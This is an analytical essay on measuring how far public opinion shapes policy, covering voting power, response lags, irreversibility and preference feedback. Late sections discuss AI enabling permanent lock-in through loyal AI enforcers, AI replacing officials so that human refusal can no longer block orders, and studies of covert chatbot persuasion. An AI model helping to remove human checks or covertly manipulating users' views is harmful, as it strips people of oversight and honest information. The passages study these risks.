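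Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested the assumption behind Penrose's rule that votes are like independent coin flips. If they were, elections with more voters would be much closer in percentage terms. The three fitted a curve in which the percentage margin of victory is proportional to $n^\alpha$, where $n$ is the number of voters. The exponent $\alpha$ would be −0.5 if votes were independent and 0 if the number of voters made no difference. The best fit was −0.16 for presidential elections in the American states from 1960 to 2000. It was also closer to 0 than to −0.5 for state legislatures, both houses of Congress and national elections in Europe.

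To find out why, they removed the correlations from the presidential data by shifting the votes in all 435 congressional districts so that each national election was a tie, and then assigning the districts to states at random. In these artificial states, $\alpha$ was −0.494, almost exactly what independence predicts. Real states differ because their districts share political leanings and because national and regional swings move many voters at once.

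Lopsided election margins are imperfect evidence that people change their minds together, because Utah would have them even if nobody there ever changed their mind. Forecast errors are better evidence, because forecasts already account for such leanings. A model that the paper describes as fairly accurate still missed state results by about 3.5 points. If a million voters in a state each decided by an independent coin flip, the error would typically be only 0.05 points. If shared changes of opinion account for the whole 3.5-point error, the formula above puts the correlation between votes at about 0.005.

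Defenders of the independence assumption reply that an index for designing constitutions should ignore how people happen to vote. The economist Dennis Leech, whom Gelman and colleagues quote, argues that we should count every possible outcome because every voter has a right to choose. Gelman and colleagues answer that treating all voters equally doesn't require treating all combinations of votes as equally likely. In some models every voter has the same role but neighbours tend to agree, and the chance of being decisive can then fall at any rate between the two rules. Their answer seems right, because the right to choose is a reason to include every combination in the range but doesn't determine their weights.

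The Shapley–Shubik index does better on the test, as it also makes the chance of being decisive inversely proportional to the number of voters. But it assumes that 3% support is as likely as 50%, which is hard to believe of most contested elections.

### Whether other groups stay where they are

When groups' opinions move together, a measure of one group's influence must specify whether the other groups' opinions stay fixed or move too. Suppose a council sets spending on parks at whatever share of the budget homeowners want and ignores renters. The two groups' opinions vary by the same amount and have a correlation of 0.8. If renters come to want 10 percentage points more and homeowners' wishes stay fixed, spending doesn't change. If homeowners' wishes move as they usually do when renters' wishes move, homeowners will want about 8 points more, and spending will rise by that amount.

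Holding the others fixed measures what renters can achieve through their own wishes, which is what we usually mean by their influence. The 8 points are still a good prediction of what will happen after renters change their minds. It also matters why the groups change their minds together. If both react to the same news, renters had no part in the rise. If renters persuaded the homeowners, they influenced the council, and holding homeowners fixed would miss that influence.

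Probabilities can mislead in the same way. Gelman (2003), in *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma*, defines a voter's power as the probability that a proposal passes if the voter says yes, minus the probability that it passes if the voter says no. If votes are independent, this difference is the voter's chance of being decisive. Under homogeneity, one voter's yes is evidence that others are likely to say yes too, so the town's proposal passes about 75% of the time when a given voter says yes and 25% when that voter says no. The difference is 50 points, although the voter is decisive only 0.1% of the time, and it would still be about 50 points if officials threw that ballot away.

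Gilens's records couldn't be used to tell which income group policy follows, because middle and high earners' preferences correlate at 0.94. Enns reports a correlation of 0.93 between men's and women's preferences. Interest groups are easier to separate from the public, since the general public's preferences correlate at only 0.13 with the positions of mass-membership groups and −0.07 with those of business groups. For the harder cases, Enns recommends methods including field experiments and audit studies, in which researchers send officials matching messages from different kinds of people. These change who is speaking and keep everything else fixed, but they usually measure whether an official replies or agrees to a meeting, not whether a law changes.

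### Sharing out the variance

Sobol indices are also harder to interpret when groups' opinions are correlated. Suppose the council gives equal weight to homeowners and renters, whose opinions follow bell curves with the same spread and a correlation of 0.8. Knowing either group's opinion alone would account for 90% of the variance in spending. The first-order indices add up to 1.8, so we can't read them as shares of the variance. Each group's total index is only 0.1, because little uncertainty remains once we know the other group's opinion.

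Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, study a solution based on the same idea as the Shapley–Shubik index. Let $c(u)$ be the share of the variance that we can account for by knowing the opinions of the groups in $u$. We imagine learning the groups' opinions one at a time, record how much each one adds, and average over every possible order. With homeowners $H$ and renters $R$ there are two orders, so the homeowners' Shapley effect is

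$$Sh_H = \tfrac{1}{2}\,c(H) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[c(H,R) - c(R)\big].$$

Here that is half of 0.9 plus half of 0.1, or 0.5. Renters also get 0.5. Shapley effects are never negative and always add up to 1. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, recommend them over an older approach that can give an input negative importance. That approach also fails when the inputs must add up to a fixed total, as the shares of voters who favour each option do.

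The results are less satisfying if the council listens only to homeowners:

| Whom the council follows | Group | First-order index | Total index | Shapley effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both equally | Homeowners | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Both equally | Renters | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Homeowners only | Homeowners | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| Homeowners only | Renters | 0.64 | 0 | 0.32 |

Renters have no influence on this council, but they get nearly a third of the variance because their opinions help to predict what homeowners want. If the two groups' opinions had a correlation of 0.94, renters would get 44%. If the groups always agreed, each would get half, whichever one the council followed. Shapley effects fairly divide the credit for predicting an outcome, but they can give credit to a group with no influence on it.

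The total index correctly gives renters a value of 0, but estimating it relies on the part of renters' opinion that homeowners' opinion doesn't predict. That part is 36% of the variance in renters' opinion when the correlation between the two groups is 0.8 and 12% when it is 0.94, and polling errors can easily be larger than that.

### Shifts with the same average size

In the earlier example, 100 towns each vote on closing their own main street, with support spread evenly from 30% to 70%. The towns are the same size, half of each town's residents vote, and voters and non-voters start with the same opinions. Each row below describes a shift that raises support among all residents by an average of 5 points. The last two columns give its effect on a single national referendum and on the separate town votes.

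| Who changes their mind | Size of their shift | Change in the national yes vote | Extra towns that close their streets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 5 points | 5 points | 12 |
| A region of 20 towns with the full spread of opinion | 25 points | 5 points | 10 |
| A region made up of the 20 least supportive towns | 25 points | 5 points | 20 |
| A region made up of the 20 most supportive towns | 25 points | 5 points | 0 |
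| The half of residents who vote | 10 points | 10 points | 25 |
| The half who don't vote | 10 points | 0 | 0 |

A shift in one region has the same effect on the national referendum as a shift across the whole country, but its effect on the town votes depends on how much support the region had to begin with. A 25-point rise raises support above one half in the least supportive towns, while the most supportive towns would have closed their streets anyway.

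A shift among the politically active has twice the effect of the national shift, because elections don't count the opinions of people who stay at home. Real differences in participation are smaller, but they follow income. Enns notes that people at the 90th percentile of income vote, volunteer and donate more than poorer people. A change of mind among them may therefore affect an election more than the same change among as many poorer people, even if officials ignore income.

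A pollster who interviewed a random sample of all residents would report the same 5-point rise in all six cases. To predict the effect on the streets, we would also need to know which towns the change came from and whether the people who changed their minds vote.

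## How long to wait for a response, and what cannot be undone

The street doesn't close as soon as enough voters change their minds. Suppose the town votes every November and the building work then takes six months. If support rises from 40% to 55% in October, the street closes in May, seven months later. If support rises in December, the change has to wait for the next vote, and the street closes after 17 months. If support rises in December but drops back to 40% in the summer, the street never closes.

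To measure influence over time, we therefore have to fix when preferences change, how long the change lasts, and when we read the outcome. The time horizon $h$ is the time between the change and the reading. With a one-year horizon, the October rise closes the street and the December rise doesn't, although the voters, the rule and the size of the rise are the same.

### How quickly American states follow opinion

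In *Policy Preferences and Policy Change*, Caughey and Warshaw (2018) studied how long American states took to respond to public opinion between 1936 and 2014. They used survey answers from about 1.5 million people to estimate how liberal each state's public was in each year, and nearly 150 policies to estimate how liberal its laws were. They scored economic issues, such as taxes and labour law, separately from social issues, such as abortion and gay rights.

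Outside the South, when opinion on social issues became more liberal by one standard deviation, social policy moved by 0.036 on the study's scale within a year. If opinion stayed at that level, policy eventually moved by 0.57, about 16 times as much. This ratio is the same in any unit, while the two numbers are hard to interpret alone because the size of a standard deviation depends on what it describes.

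The larger number is the long-run multiplier, the total eventual change in the outcome after a permanent one-unit change in preferences. We can derive it from the yearly effect and the persistence of policy. Let $P_t$ be opinion in year $t$ and $Y_t$ policy in that year:

$$Y_t = \rho Y_{t-1} + \beta P_{t-1} + \text{other causes}.$$

Here $\beta = 0.036$ is the yearly effect and $\rho = 0.935$ is the persistence, so 93.5% of any movement in policy is still there a year later. Suppose opinion becomes one unit more liberal and stays there. After a year, policy has moved by 0.036. After two years, 93.5% of that movement remains and opinion has added another 0.036, which makes about 0.070. After $h$ years, the total is

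$$\beta(1+\rho+\rho^2+\dots+\rho^{h-1}) = \beta\,\frac{1-\rho^h}{1-\rho}.$$

As $h$ grows, $\rho^h$ shrinks toward zero and the total approaches $\beta/(1-\rho) = 0.036/0.065$, or about 0.55. The published 0.57 differs only because the two inputs are rounded.

| Years after opinion changes | Movement in policy | Share of the eventual movement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.036 | 7% |
| 4 | 0.13 | 24% |
| 10 | 0.27 | 49% |
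| 50 | 0.53 | 97% |

Half of the effect appears within a little more than ten years, and 95% within about 45. Measuring for only four years, as Gilens did, would capture about a quarter of the response.

In the 2023 Niskanen Center podcast episode *Can state politicians be held accountable to the public?*, Warshaw attributes the delay to a strong bias towards existing policy. Legislators can deal with only so many things in a session, and many people can block a proposal. Warshaw's example is the expansion of Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Only a handful of states adopted the expansion at first, but more did so as it became popular, including some with Republican governments. Virginia adopted it after the 2017 election, in which Democrats gained seats without winning the legislature.

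Steven Rogers, the other guest, suspects that weak accountability is part of the problem. From 2001 to 2020, about 35% of state legislators in single-member districts faced no challenger in either the primary or the general election, and only about 11% of voters could name their state representative. If the legislature's calendar causes the delay, voters can expect to get their way eventually, but if weak accountability causes it, legislators might stop responding altogether as accountability weakens further. Warshaw reports that gerrymandering, which protects incumbents, reduces the match between policy and opinion.

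### Why a comparison between states gives a larger number

When Caughey and Warshaw compared states with one another instead of following them over time, they got a slope of 0.82, about 23 times the yearly effect. Time accounts for part of the gap. If one state's public has been more liberal than another's for decades, the difference between their laws today includes decades of accumulated responses.

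But accumulation can explain a slope of only about 0.57, the most that the yearly responses add up to. The rest probably comes from lasting differences between states, such as religion, wealth and party history, that affect both what people want and what legislators do. The yearly model removes much of the effect of these differences by holding last year's policy fixed, since they have already affected that policy. Living under liberal laws may also make people more liberal, which would raise the slope between states without any response by legislators.

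A comparison between states at one moment has no clear time horizon, because it mixes responses to recent opinion, responses to old opinion, and the effects of other causes.

### How much of the long run is extrapolation

The long-run multiplier is very sensitive to the estimate of persistence. If the true persistence were 0.95 instead of 0.935, the multiplier would be 0.72, and half of the response would occur within 13.5 years. If it were 0.92, the multiplier would be 0.45, and half would occur within 8.3 years. The movement after four years would be about 0.13 in all three cases. We can estimate short-run responses fairly directly, but the long-run figure depends on assuming that the same pattern continues for decades. The study covers 79 years, which is too short to contain two separate 45-year periods.

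The calculation also relies on the yearly effect staying constant, but MIT News reports that responsiveness was stronger after 1972. The model is linear, so it would not fit a state that, like the second parks council, followed small shifts but refused large ones.

Another assumption concerns when the effect arrives. De Boef and Keele, in *Taking Time Seriously* (2008), recommend starting from a more general model in which opinion can have both an immediate effect $\beta_0$ and a delayed effect $\beta_1$. The long-run multiplier is then

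$$\frac{\beta_0+\beta_1}{1-\rho}.$$

One of De Boef and Keele's simulated examples has an immediate effect of 0.5, a delayed effect of 0.25 and a persistence of 0.75, so the total long-run effect, or multiplier, is 3. A researcher who stopped at the immediate effect would see a sixth of that total. Leaving out a term that belongs in the model biases the estimate of the long-run effect. De Boef and Keele found 73 articles in three leading political science journals from 1995 to 2005 that used this kind of data, and only 10 either began with a general model or tested whether their simpler one was justified.

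### What it costs to wait

The longest horizon captures the whole response, but it isn't always the best choice. Over 45 years, recessions, court rulings, new technologies and federal laws also change policy, and we have to separate their effects from the effect of opinion. By then, the public is also mostly different people. Someone who was 40 when opinion shifted would be 85 by the time 95% of the response had arrived, so influence this slow belongs more to the public as an institution than to the people who wanted the change.

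Opinion also drifts. If the liberal shift faded by 5% a year instead of lasting forever, with the same yearly effect and persistence, policy would peak after about 17 years at 0.24, less than half the long-run figure, and then move back. The long-run multiplier describes the effect of a preference that changes once and then stays fixed for half a century, which hardly ever happens with real opinion.

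A short-lived shift in opinion has even less effect. If opinion shifts by one unit for four years and then returns, policy moves by 0.13 and starts to drift back, and ten years after the original shift only 0.09 is left. A permanent shift would have produced 0.27 by then. The slow response is partly good, because it keeps a government from acting on every passing mood. American opinion seems to last long enough that the delay often doesn't matter, since Page and Shapiro found few reversals. It matters more after a disaster, when people may want something badly for two years and then lose interest.

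Researchers may also stop measuring too soon without meaning to. MIT News quotes Caughey's example of a public that wants a $15 minimum wage when the law sets it at $7. The gap between policy and opinion gradually narrows, and pollsters often then stop asking because the issue is no longer controversial. The questions they keep asking are therefore disproportionately those on which policy hasn't caught up, which can make a government look less responsive than it is.

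A week-long swing in opinion that coincides with an election could affect who represents a district for years after voters change their minds back. *Longterm consequences of election results* compares districts that a party narrowly won with districts it narrowly lost, where chance effectively decided which party got the seat. A decade later, the winning party was still more likely than not to hold the seat. In the US Senate and the lower chambers of state legislatures, this was true even three decades later.

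The pattern doesn't hold for whole states. According to *Dynamic Democracy* (2024), a review of Caughey and Warshaw's book of the same name, a party that narrowly wins a governorship or a state house tends to lose votes at the next election. So voters undo some of the effect of a brief swing, though not necessarily in the same district.

No single horizon suits every purpose. Four years is about right for asking whether a campaign will succeed during one government's term, while a decade or more is better for asking whether a public can change the direction of its laws. As with the size of the change, it is better to publish the whole table than a single row.

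### When the outcome doesn't come back

In the model of the American states, if the public becomes more liberal and then returns to its old views, policy also returns to where it was, as slowly as it changed. Many other outcomes show hysteresis, which means they depend on past preferences as well as present ones, so reversing a change in preferences doesn't reverse its effect.

Suppose that 501 votes are still enough to close the street, but the town's charter requires two thirds of voters to reopen it. That takes 668 votes, so the street reopens only if support for keeping it closed falls to 333 or fewer. With 400 supporters, the street stays as it was, whether open or closed. The response curve therefore splits into two, one for towns with open streets and one for towns with closed ones, and the two curves differ from 334 to 500 supporters.

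What counts as a large change now depends on its direction. If the street is open and 400 people support closing it, 101 others have to change their minds to close it. If it is closed and 550 people support the closure, 217 of them have to change their minds to reopen it. Someone who tested only the first change would overestimate how easily people could reopen the street later.

Real referendums also leave lasting differences. A comparison of more than 800 policies in close state referendums in the US since 1900 found that passing a policy made it over 40 percentage points more likely to be in force 20, 40 or even 100 years later. Because the votes were close, states that passed a policy began with almost the same support for it as states that rejected it, so initial opinion can't explain the difference.

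The difference between passing and failing was smaller for land conservation, because towns that narrowly rejected a proposal often tried again. They later passed about 0.28 more conservation referendums on average than towns that had narrowly approved one, and second attempts succeeded about half the time. People who lose a vote to protect a field can ask for another until someone builds on it.

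These results are evidence of persistence, which is weaker than irreversibility. A policy may still be in force after 40 years because nobody has wanted to repeal it. To find out whether people could repeal it, we would have to know what happened in places where a clear majority turned against it.

### An option that closes before the response arrives

Suppose the regional government will take over the town's main street in ten years. After that, the town can no longer close the street, but if it is already closed, it will stay closed. The town would need twelve years to close the street after a change of mind, because it has to hold hearings, borrow money and build a bypass.

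If today 60% of voters come to want the street closed, the street is open in five, twelve or fifty years, and $\Delta Y$ is zero at every horizon. Without the coming takeover, $\Delta Y$ would be 1 at any horizon of twelve years or more, with the same voters, council and procedures.

To have any effect, the voters had to change their minds at least twelve years before the takeover, and that deadline passed two years ago. The town will keep its legal right to close the street for another ten years, but voters who change their minds now are too late to use it. The last useful date for a change of mind is the date the option closes minus the time a response takes.

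When a response is gradual, a deadline cuts off part of the effect. If a state lost its power over social policy ten years after opinion shifted, only about half of the policy change would have happened by then, and the rest never would.

The town could still avoid this by responding faster. If it could agree to close the street first and build the bypass afterwards, the response might take three years, and voters would have seven more years to change their minds. Measuring only the final outcome doesn't show whether people lack influence because officials won't listen or because there isn't enough time.

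### The value of keeping options open

If people may want something different later, that is a reason to keep options open now, even when closing them looks slightly better. The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974) worked this out for wild land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, which considers whether to develop land that nobody could later restore, when its future value is unknown.

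Suppose the town can sell a meadow to a builder for $100,000 now, or in ten years for the equivalent of $90,000 in today's money. If the town keeps the meadow, it is equally likely to turn out to be worth $180,000 to residents or nothing. Someone who ignores the chance of learning which would sell now, because $100,000 is more than the meadow's average value of $90,000.

But in ten years the town will know. If the meadow turns out to be valuable, the town keeps it, and it is worth $180,000. If it turns out to be worthless, the town sells it for $90,000. The average is $135,000, so waiting is better by $35,000. The gain comes from being able to act on what people turn out to want. It doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, since the calculation uses only averages.

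Arrow and Fisher called the extra value of learning quasi-option value. In the example it is $45,000, the difference between the value of keeping the meadow with the chance to learn ($135,000) and without that chance ($90,000). *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes this from Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's option value, which is the net value of preserving the meadow when learning is possible. That value is $35,000, because it also subtracts what the town gives up by not selling now.

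The OECD lists three conditions for quasi-option value: an irreversible choice, uncertainty, and the opportunity to learn more. If the town would know no more in ten years than it does today, waiting would have no extra value and the town should sell. The OECD also points out that costs can be irreversible, as when a country builds a fishing fleet that has no other use. Refusing to act can close options too, and if the builder will go elsewhere and leave the town without houses it later needs, the argument for waiting weakens or fails.

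When measuring influence, we treat residents' preferences as what the town learns in ten years. If the town sells the meadow now, the outcome will be the same whatever residents come to want, so responsiveness is zero from then on. Quasi-option value measures that loss. It depends on the probabilities we give to future preferences, so someone who is sure that nobody will ever care about the meadow will calculate it as zero.

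### Why waiting can also close an option

In the meadow example, the meadow is still there after ten years, but a technology already in use changes while people learn about it. The British academic David Collingridge described this problem, now known as Collingridge's dilemma, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. When a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody understands its effects well enough to know how to change it. By the time the effects are clear, firms, laws and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

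The dilemma affects both parts of a measure of influence, what people want and how the system responds. Early on, the system would respond, but people have few definite wishes. By the time they know what to ask for, the response is weak, so an early measurement that correctly found a responsive system would be out of date. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, for much the same reason that Arrow and Fisher gave for keeping options open.

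Writers on technology call the general process path dependence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) defines it as past decisions constraining present choices, and lock-in as particular choices becoming difficult to reverse. It attributes lock-in less to a technology being better than to sunk costs, established routines and the advantages of doing what everyone else does. *Expert Assessment* (2025), on the environmental risks of AI, defines lock-in more strictly, as a past choice making the alternatives inaccessible. It argues that expensive, long-lived infrastructure for AI creates this kind of inertia. In the terms used here, path dependence makes the response to a change in preferences take longer, and strict lock-in prevents the response.

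*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) models how lock-in could arise when many people delegate work to AI without checking the results. It adapts an equation by the economist Brian Arthur, so that the payoff from delegating is

$$\frac{P_A(n_A)}{C_A} + r\,n_A,$$

where $n_A$ is the number of people who delegate, $P_A$ is the quality of the results, $C_A$ is the effort involved, and $r$ measures the advantage of doing the same as others.

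Invented numbers can illustrate the trap. Suppose each person's payoff is quality divided by effort, plus 0.5 if they work the same way as everyone else. Doing the work yourself gives quality 1 for effort 1, so when everybody works without AI, each person gets 1.5. The first person to delegate gets quality 0.9 for effort 0.5, a payoff of 1.8 even without the extra 0.5, so delegating spreads. Once everyone delegates, undetected errors build up and quality falls to 0.4. Each person's payoff is then 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3, which is lower than at the start, but anyone who stops delegating while the others continue gets only 1.

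In this example, people could all gain by going back together, but no one gains by going back alone. So whether the situation counts as locked in depends on whether we imagine people's preferences changing separately or together, and on whether people have a means of acting together, such as a law.

### The argument that AI could make outcomes permanent

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could lock in arrangements that people could not undo even if they collectively changed their minds. Every regime so far has depended on human supporters, whose loyalty can waver, but a regime could much more easily make the loyalty of AI supporters permanent. Advanced AI might also allow people or countries to make binding commitments that last indefinitely. If a single global government with no rival states adopted a constitution enforced this way, that constitution might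 last an extremely long time.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, the philosopher William MacAskill estimates that about a third of the variance in the future's value will disappear this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. Forethought's summary, *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, lists possible mechanisms, including institutions enforced by AI, a global concentration of power, the settlement of space and the first immortal beings. MacAskill isn't confident that these will happen, but he thinks they are likely enough to matter.

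The evidence for all this is thin. Cold Takes' *Weak point in most important century*, an earlier essay by a proponent, says that its own main discussion of lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy" and had no in-depth technical report behind it. Direct evidence is also unlikely. *Here Are The Pathways* defines lock-in as a feature of the world staying stable for centuries, millennia or longer, and nobody can observe that in time to act on it. The argument therefore has to rest on mechanisms, and the loyalty mechanism seems the strongest to me because it removes a check that has limited every earlier government.

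An outcome that no change in preferences could alter for the next 50 years is already locked in for most people alive now, so people measuring influence don't need to settle whether it could last for a thousand years.

### Healthy readings just before the loss

Suppose residents of the town that will lose control of its street in ten years asked for a dozen other large road projects over several decades, and the town completed each one twelve years after the request. A researcher who reads this record today would give the town the highest possible score, but the score covers only wishes that are at least twelve years old, because the town hasn't had time to finish anything more recent.

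| When residents come to want the street closed | When the town could finish | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years ago | In 7 years | Closes |
| 2 years ago | In 10 years | Closes just in time |
| 1 year ago | In 11 years | Stays open |
| Today | In 12 years | Stays open |

The town lost its ability to respond to new wishes about the street two years ago, but the first failure will not show up for another ten years. A shorter horizon would not give a researcher an earlier warning, because over two years the town can still grant small requests, such as a new crossing, as quickly as ever. The researcher would get that warning by comparing how long a response takes with how long the option will stay open. The same comparison would apply to a collective wish to reverse the use of AI.

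Capacity can also vanish at a threshold. Suppose a president needs 1,000 officials to carry out orders, and any 300 of them can block an order by refusing. The president replaces 100 officials a year with AI systems that never refuse. After seven years, the 300 remaining human officials can still block an order if they all refuse. After eight years, only 200 remain, and they can't. A yearly check of whether officials could block an order would show no change until the eighth year.

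Asking what share of the human officials would have to refuse the order to block it gives more warning than asking whether they could block it. The yes-or-no answer stays the same, while the share rises every year, from 30% at the start to 50% after four years, 75% after six and 100% after seven, when a single loyal official is enough to let the order through.

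## When outcomes and AI systems shape the preferences themselves

The calculations so far have mostly treated changes in what people want as coming from outside, as when support for closing the street rises by 15 points for no stated reason. But councils campaign, newspapers take sides, and people get used to the street they have. This feedback is called preference endogeneity. Because of it, when wishes and outcomes match, the outcome may have shaped the wishes rather than followed them.

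### Sour grapes and thermostats

In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the fable in his 1983 book *Sour Grapes* to describe people whose wishes adjust to what they can get. As in Gaventa's mining valley, repeated defeats might do this to voters who wanted the street closed. The open street would then match their wishes, although nobody had done anything for them.

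Choosing an option can also make people value it more. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews experiments that found this effect, most often when people's first preference was weak or uncertain. If the street closes, residents who never had a firm view about the closure may therefore come to favor it.

Demand can also fall because people got what they asked for. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, compares the public to a thermostat, which turns on the heat when a room is too cold and turns it off once the room is warm. In a passage quoted in The Monkey Cage's *The Public Is a Thermostat* (2010), the public "adjusts its preferences for more spending downward when appropriations increase". Wlezien and Stuart Soroka later extended the model from the United States to Canada and Britain.

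Suppose residents want parks to get 25% of the budget and the council spends 20%. Most tell a pollster they want more. The council then raises spending to 25%, and hardly anyone asks for more, though nobody has changed their mind about the right amount. A researcher who compares each poll with that year's budget would see demand fall as spending rose, and might conclude that the council defied public opinion. To avoid this mistake, the researcher has to compare this year's demand with next year's spending, or ask people what level they want.

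The Monkey Cage raised the possibility that an apparent shift to the right in American opinion was a response of this kind to a more active government. If so, what people wanted next changed, but their underlying values may have stayed the same.

### When policy and preferences move towards each other

A simple model shows how much adaptation and persuasion can hide. It is an illustration, not an estimate for any real government. Every year, the council closes a share $b$ of the gap between what it spends on parks and what residents want. Residents' wishes close a share $c$ of the same gap from the other side, because people get used to current spending or the council talks them round. If $P_t$ is the share of the budget that residents want for parks in year $t$ and $Y_t$ is the share that the council spends,

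$$Y_{t+1} = Y_t + b(P_t - Y_t), \qquad P_{t+1} = P_t - c(P_t - Y_t).$$

Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the gap is multiplied by $1-b-c$ every year. If residents' wishes suddenly move away from current spending by $D$, spending moves by $bD$ in the first year, $bD(1-b-c)$ in the second, and so on. The total is

$$bD\left[1 + (1-b-c) + (1-b-c)^2 + \dots\right] = D\,\frac{b}{b+c}.$$

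Let $b$ be 0.065, the speed at which policy approached its long-run level in Caughey and Warshaw's model of the American states. Spending starts at 20% of the budget, and residents come to want 30%.

| Share of the gap that wishes close each year, $c$ | Spending after 10 years | Gap after 10 years | Where spending and wishes both end up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.9% | 5.1 points | 30% |
| 0.065 | 23.8% | 2.5 points | 25% |
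| 0.26 | 22.0% | 0.2 points | 22% |

The gap eventually closes in every row, so congruence becomes perfect whether residents got all of the change they wanted, half of it or a fifth. After ten years, congruence is best in the bottom row, where residents got the smallest share of what they wanted.

Comparing the change in spending with the change in wishes doesn't help either. In the bottom row, residents end up wanting 2 points more than they did at the start and the council spends 2 points more, which looks like a perfect response. We can see that the response was weak only if somebody recorded that residents once wanted 10 points more. A poll that asks whether the town should spend more or less on parks wouldn't record this, because the answers depend on the gap between wishes and spending, which shrinks in all three rows.

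The formula for $\Delta Y$ assumed that preferences move to $P'$ and stay there. If we hold residents' wishes at 30%, spending reaches 30% in every row, because the council responds at the same speed in all of them. If we let their wishes react, spending rises by 10, 5 or 2 points. The first calculation measures what residents could get if their wishes stayed fixed, and the second measures what they will get. Both are worth reporting, because a large difference means that most of the adjustment comes from the residents.

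A high $c$ isn't always a sign of lost influence. The model gives the same numbers whether residents tried some of the extra parks and found them less useful than they expected, or the council owns the only newspaper.

### Leaders and television news

Leaders can also persuade the public before they change policy. Theodore Roosevelt described deciding what the people ought to think and then doing his best to get them to think it. If a president persuades the public to want a policy and then adopts it, policy appears to follow opinion.

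*Dynamic Opinion Representation* (Holmberg, 1997) compared how the opinions of voters and members of parliament changed in Sweden on 18 issues. Surveys had asked both groups about each issue at least twice between 1968 and 1994, which gave 30 comparisons. In half of them, voters moved towards the members' position. In a third, the members moved towards the voters, and in the rest the two groups' opinions didn't move in parallel.

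Agreement between voters and parliament increased in 53% of the cases where voters did the moving (roughly 8 of 15) and in about 40% of the cases where members did (roughly 4 of 10). This fits the model, but with so few cases the difference could easily be chance. Holmberg's method records who moved towards whom but not why. Voters may have moved towards their representatives because both were reacting to the same events.

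In *What Moves Public Opinion?*, Page, Shapiro and Dempsey (1987) tried to identify what changes public opinion in the United States. They took 80 policy questions that pollsters had asked twice, about three months apart on average. For each question, they coded the relevant television news from two months before the first poll until the second. They recorded who was speaking or acting in each story, such as the president, an expert or a commentator, and whether that source favoured the policy.

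Each commentary favouring a policy was associated with a rise in support of more than 4 percentage points, and each report of an expert's view or a research study with a rise of about 3 points. Each statement by a popular president was associated with a rise of about half a point, though this estimate was not statistically significant, and statements by unpopular presidents had no apparent effect. Opinion tended to move against the positions that interest groups took. If the estimates are taken literally, two favourable commentaries and one expert report would be enough to carry the town's vote on the street.

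Page and colleagues doubted that a few remarks by a newsreader had so much power. They thought the commentary might stand for a wider consensus among journalists and officials, which reached the public in many other ways. They also couldn't rule out that broadcasters followed opinion because they wanted an audience, and they were convinced that presidents and the public influence each other. That mutual influence is a problem for Page and Shapiro's earlier finding that opinion affected policy more than policy affected opinion. As Holmberg points out, that study did not examine how far leaders had shaped opinion beforehand.

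### How far AI systems can move opinion

Experiments avoid reverse causation because researchers randomly assign who talks to whom. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations in total. In the first three, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 15 minutes, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic. The table shows how much further each kind of persuader moved people than the control conversation did.

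| Persuader | Effect on agreement |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| The best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching with the AI that beat them | 9.7 points |
| AI systems | about 13 points |

The AI systems seem to have been more persuasive because they made more checkable claims, about 37 per conversation. When the researchers limited an AI system to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Accurate and inaccurate claims persuaded people about equally, and people could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up.

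Most of the effect had faded when the team questioned 2,782 of the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. An earlier experiment, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that 36% to 42% of the effect it measured remained after one month.

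A short-lived effect can still matter if it coincides with a vote. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, 48% of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI system. Suppose an AI system talks to all 601 opponents of closing the street the day before the vote and converts the same proportion. That adds about 288 votes, and the closure passes with 688. If the conversions fade as much as the average effect did, only about 40 of the converts remain ten months later, and support is back to roughly 440. But the street stays closed under the charter that requires two thirds of voters to reopen it.

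This example assumes that every opponent agrees to a long political conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people don't ask for one. They assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

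Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The open conversation's effect was about 11 times as large in standard deviations and about 21 times as large in percentage points. The difference between these ratios, which is partly due to rounding, is another reason to report both units.

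*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in experiments with 19,145 people that leading AI models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. But in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), a model shifted people's views when instructed to argue for one side and had no detectable effect when it simply provided information. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no evidence so far that the large effects in experiments carry over to real campaigns.

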